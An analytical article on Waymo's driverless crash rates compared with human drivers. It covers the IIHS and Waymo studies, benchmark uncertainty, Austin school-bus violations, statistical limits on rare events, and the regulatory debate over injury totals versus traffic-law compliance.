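Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), did this for about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Robotaxi companies had to report even scratches, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the written accounts of 736 crashes from all companies and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, along with the doubtful cases. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

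Waymo publishes a newer and larger comparison on its website, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in those cities and Atlanta, again on surface streets only. Its human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report.

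| Comparison | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Waymo | Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | Crash with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in the two Waymo rows are rough calculations from the published rates and differences. They account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes belong in that row, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Adding two or three of these unknown cases could double the count, but Waymo's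 rate would still be far below the human rate.

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newer figures also show reductions, over almost five times as many miles.

The advantage varies widely by type of crash. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and nine with cyclists, compared with 65. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. These now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

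Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo and two in which a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle. Waymo's rate of hitting the car ahead was 91% lower than the rate for human drivers. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. There were three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower.

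Jang found a similar pattern without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. This method can include companies that hide their mileage, but it can't show whether their cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

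### How much the benchmark matters

The human crash rate is less certain than Waymo's. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27, but for a wider area that includes Oakland and without correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human rate by Waymo's figures and 76% below it by those of Teoh and colleagues.

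A harsher test compares Waymo's own injury rate in the city, 0.67, with the lower human benchmark of 1.27. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that human drivers often don't report. Waymo's injury rate is therefore lower than either human benchmark, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which one is used. For all reportable crashes in San Francisco, with or without injuries, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was only 35% lower.

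Empty cars also lower the injury figures for driverless cars, because nobody inside them can get hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the car had no occupants. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones involved an injury, a gap of about 38 percentage points. Among driverless cars with somebody aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its lead in airbag crashes is also 82%. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the lead, but they still explain some of the difference in injuries.

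Some critics doubt that the comparison is possible. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, partly agrees. He says the results show that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale", but that the present system can't keep track of a large expansion.

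The precision of a comparison between Waymo and American drivers depends mainly on the number of events in the smaller group, so it matters less that Waymo has driven far fewer miles than the trillions Americans drive. Waymo's cars had 182 injury crashes where about 1,023 were expected, a difference far larger than chance would produce.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, including every entry into a closed freeway lane, which is a bigger limitation for rule-breaking. It also pools all software releases, so a fault that appeared in one release and lasted two months would hardly affect the total.

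### Fewer injuries, same violation

A fleet can repeat one dangerous mistake and still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, because that mistake adds little to the total. In late 2025, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have had about 7.5 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 1.3.

In the same months, Waymo's cars illegally passed about 1.5 school buses a week in Austin. If one such pass in 10,000 injured somebody (an invented figure), the passes would add 0.00015 injury crashes a week. A hundred times as many passes would add 0.015, which would be too small to notice next to 1.3.

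The injury total therefore can't show whether the school-bus fault exists or whether an update has fixed it. Waymo's safety lead also doesn't depend on how its cars treat school buses, since almost half of the 841 injury crashes it claims to have avoided would have happened at intersections.

### Twenty-five violations and no collision

Before Waymo finished its school-bus repair in November 2025, Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations between them, and none had caused a collision. Let *p* be the chance that one violation leads to a collision. If the violations are independent, the chance of getting through all 25 without one is (1 − *p*)^25. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

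(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

So if one violation in nine (11%) led to a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing 25 violations in a row without one. The 11% is therefore an upper limit on the collision rate, not an estimate of it. The 3/*n* rule used earlier is a shortcut for this calculation and gives 12%.

The calculation also assumes that the 25 violations were independent trials. Several involved the same software, and perhaps similar streets and buses. If the violations were so alike that they provided only as much information as eight independent trials, the limit would rise to 31%.

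Regulators should not wait for the thousands of collision-free violations it would take to bring the limit below one in 1,000. Simulations, or closed-track tests with dummies, could measure how a car responds to a hidden child without putting a real child in danger.

### Two hundred and fifty million miles without a death

For deaths, the problem is how rarely they happen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the US fatal crash rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 0.012 × *M* deaths in *M* million miles. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.012*M*), which falls to 5% when

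*M* = 3.0 / 0.012 = 250

If the human rate is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a company needs about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its self-driving cars have a lower rate. It needs 272 million miles if the human rate is 1.1, and 214 million if it is 1.4. With one death, the requirement at the 1.2 rate rises to about 395 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, but says this is not enough to detect a significant difference in deaths between its cars and human drivers in the areas where it operates. It does not publish deaths as a separate category. Its figures for serious injuries include deaths, and they give a usable result after fewer miles because those crashes are more common.

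The mileage needed also depends on how researchers calculate the human rate. Teoh and colleagues count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash and leave out freeways, which gives a human rate of about 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. They found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

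These calculations assume that the same unchanging driver drove all the miles. Waymo has reported driving over four million miles a week, and at four million a week it would take more than a year to collect 250 million. By then the company would have replaced its original software, probably several times.

### One driver in thousands of cars

Robotaxis that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, as happened when seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May 2026. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, so if one driver misreads a row of cones, the next may read it correctly.

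Failures with the same long-run rate can be spread out or happen all at once. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, each car might have a one in 3,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one car fails each day, and the police and tow trucks can cope. If a shared fault causes all the failures, all 3,000 cars fail together about once every eight years on average. Waymo came closer to the second case during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, when many of its cars stopped in the streets.

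Shared faults also make a count less informative than it looks. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of events, *m* is the number in each group of related events, and *ρ* measures how alike events in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 20 entries into closed lanes fall into groups of five, with *ρ* at 0.8. They provide about as much information as five independent entries. An investigator who treats them as 20 independent entries will be too confident about the rate.

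Software also makes repairs faster. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars for the school-bus fault in less than two weeks, faster than any driving course could change the habits of 3,000 people. But an update can also spread a fault across the fleet, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Companies can limit the damage by first installing a release on a small part of the fleet and watching how those cars behave around school buses, closures and police. This may still miss a rare fault, because a few dozen cars might not meet enough stopped buses to reveal it.

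### Harm without a known violation

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV towards the school. Waymo reported minor injuries.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened investigation PE26001 five days later to determine whether the car had used "appropriate caution" near a school at that hour. The document doesn't allege that the car broke a traffic rule. The agency also planned to examine how the software should behave in such places, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles because they all use the same fifth-generation driving system.

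A car can keep to the speed limit and still be going too fast for the situation. Suppose a child steps out 8 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 15 mph, the car stops in about 6.6 metres. At 25 mph, which might be legal, it hits the child at about 21 mph. These numbers are illustrative, not a reconstruction of the Santa Monica collision, and a careful human driver might have hit the child too.

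Counting violations would miss a crash like this if the car broke no rule. Mandatory reporting caught it because the order requires a report whenever a vehicle hits a pedestrian. Mandatory reporting missed the 25 school-bus violations because nobody was hurt, and only cameras and witnesses revealed them.

### Total injuries or lawful conduct

Safety officials and researchers disagree about how much a specific violation should count against a fleet that injures fewer people overall. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, says people should judge these cars on data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video". In a statement in CDOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record.

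Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites a RAND Corporation model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. One of Koopman's readers says that most drivers commit ten or more moving violations a day, and that driverless cars have to improve on that record.

Koopman wants companies and regulators to act on dangerous violations before anyone gets hurt. He asks when a company should have to take its cars off the road once there is proof that they break a traffic law, and whether outsiders should have a say in that decision. He would like federal tests of how cars behave around school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He concedes that passing wouldn't prove a car safe, but says the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the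 road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall.

People who judge by total injuries have a strong counterargument, because taking the cars off the road can also lead to injuries. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop for about eight hours each school day. Suppose Waymo's cars drove 100,000 miles a week during those hours (an invented figure) and human drivers would have replaced every mile. At Waymo's Austin rates of 0.52 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.25 for human drivers, the pause would have caused about 0.27 extra injury crashes a week, or roughly one every four weeks. To justify the pause on injuries alone, each of the 1.5 weekly school-bus violations would have needed an 18% chance of hurting somebody. That is more than the 11% upper limit calculated above, and the true chance was probably far below that limit.

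The calculation has weaknesses. It counts a sore neck and a child's death equally, as one injury crash each. The human crash rate it uses as a benchmark for Waymo may be too high, and some riders would have taken a bus or stayed at home without Waymo. A better argument for Koopman's side than disputing the numbers is that Waymo could have restricted its cars around school buses without shutting down its whole service, and that its good record at intersections does not justify passing a school bus while it is loading.

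Checking whether a fleet obeys traffic law also reveals problems earlier than counting deaths. It takes hundreds of millions of miles to find out whether a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do, but 19 videos were enough to show that something was wrong in Austin. Crash and death totals also don't show who bears the risk. A fleet could make roads safer for most people but more dangerous for children at bus stops or workers behind cones. As Teoh and colleagues point out, a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a fleet "safe", since that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

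Injury totals are the better guide to whether a fleet should be on the road at all, and they are strong evidence against banning Waymo over a handful of videos. Koopman has the stronger case once a company knows that its cars repeat a particular dangerous violation, because the company can usually restrict the cars in that situation and keep most of the benefit elsewhere. That case is weaker for technical violations that are sometimes safer than following the rule, such as crossing a double yellow line to get around a hazard.

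Federal regulators are considering both kinds of measure. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is working on requirements for how driverless cars behave. The federal regulatory agenda lists an NHTSA plan to develop repeatable tests of driving skills and identify ways to track safety outcomes. To track outcomes as rates, NHTSA would need the mileage that it declined in May 2026 to collect routinely. For violations such as passing a school bus, it would also need the number of encounters.
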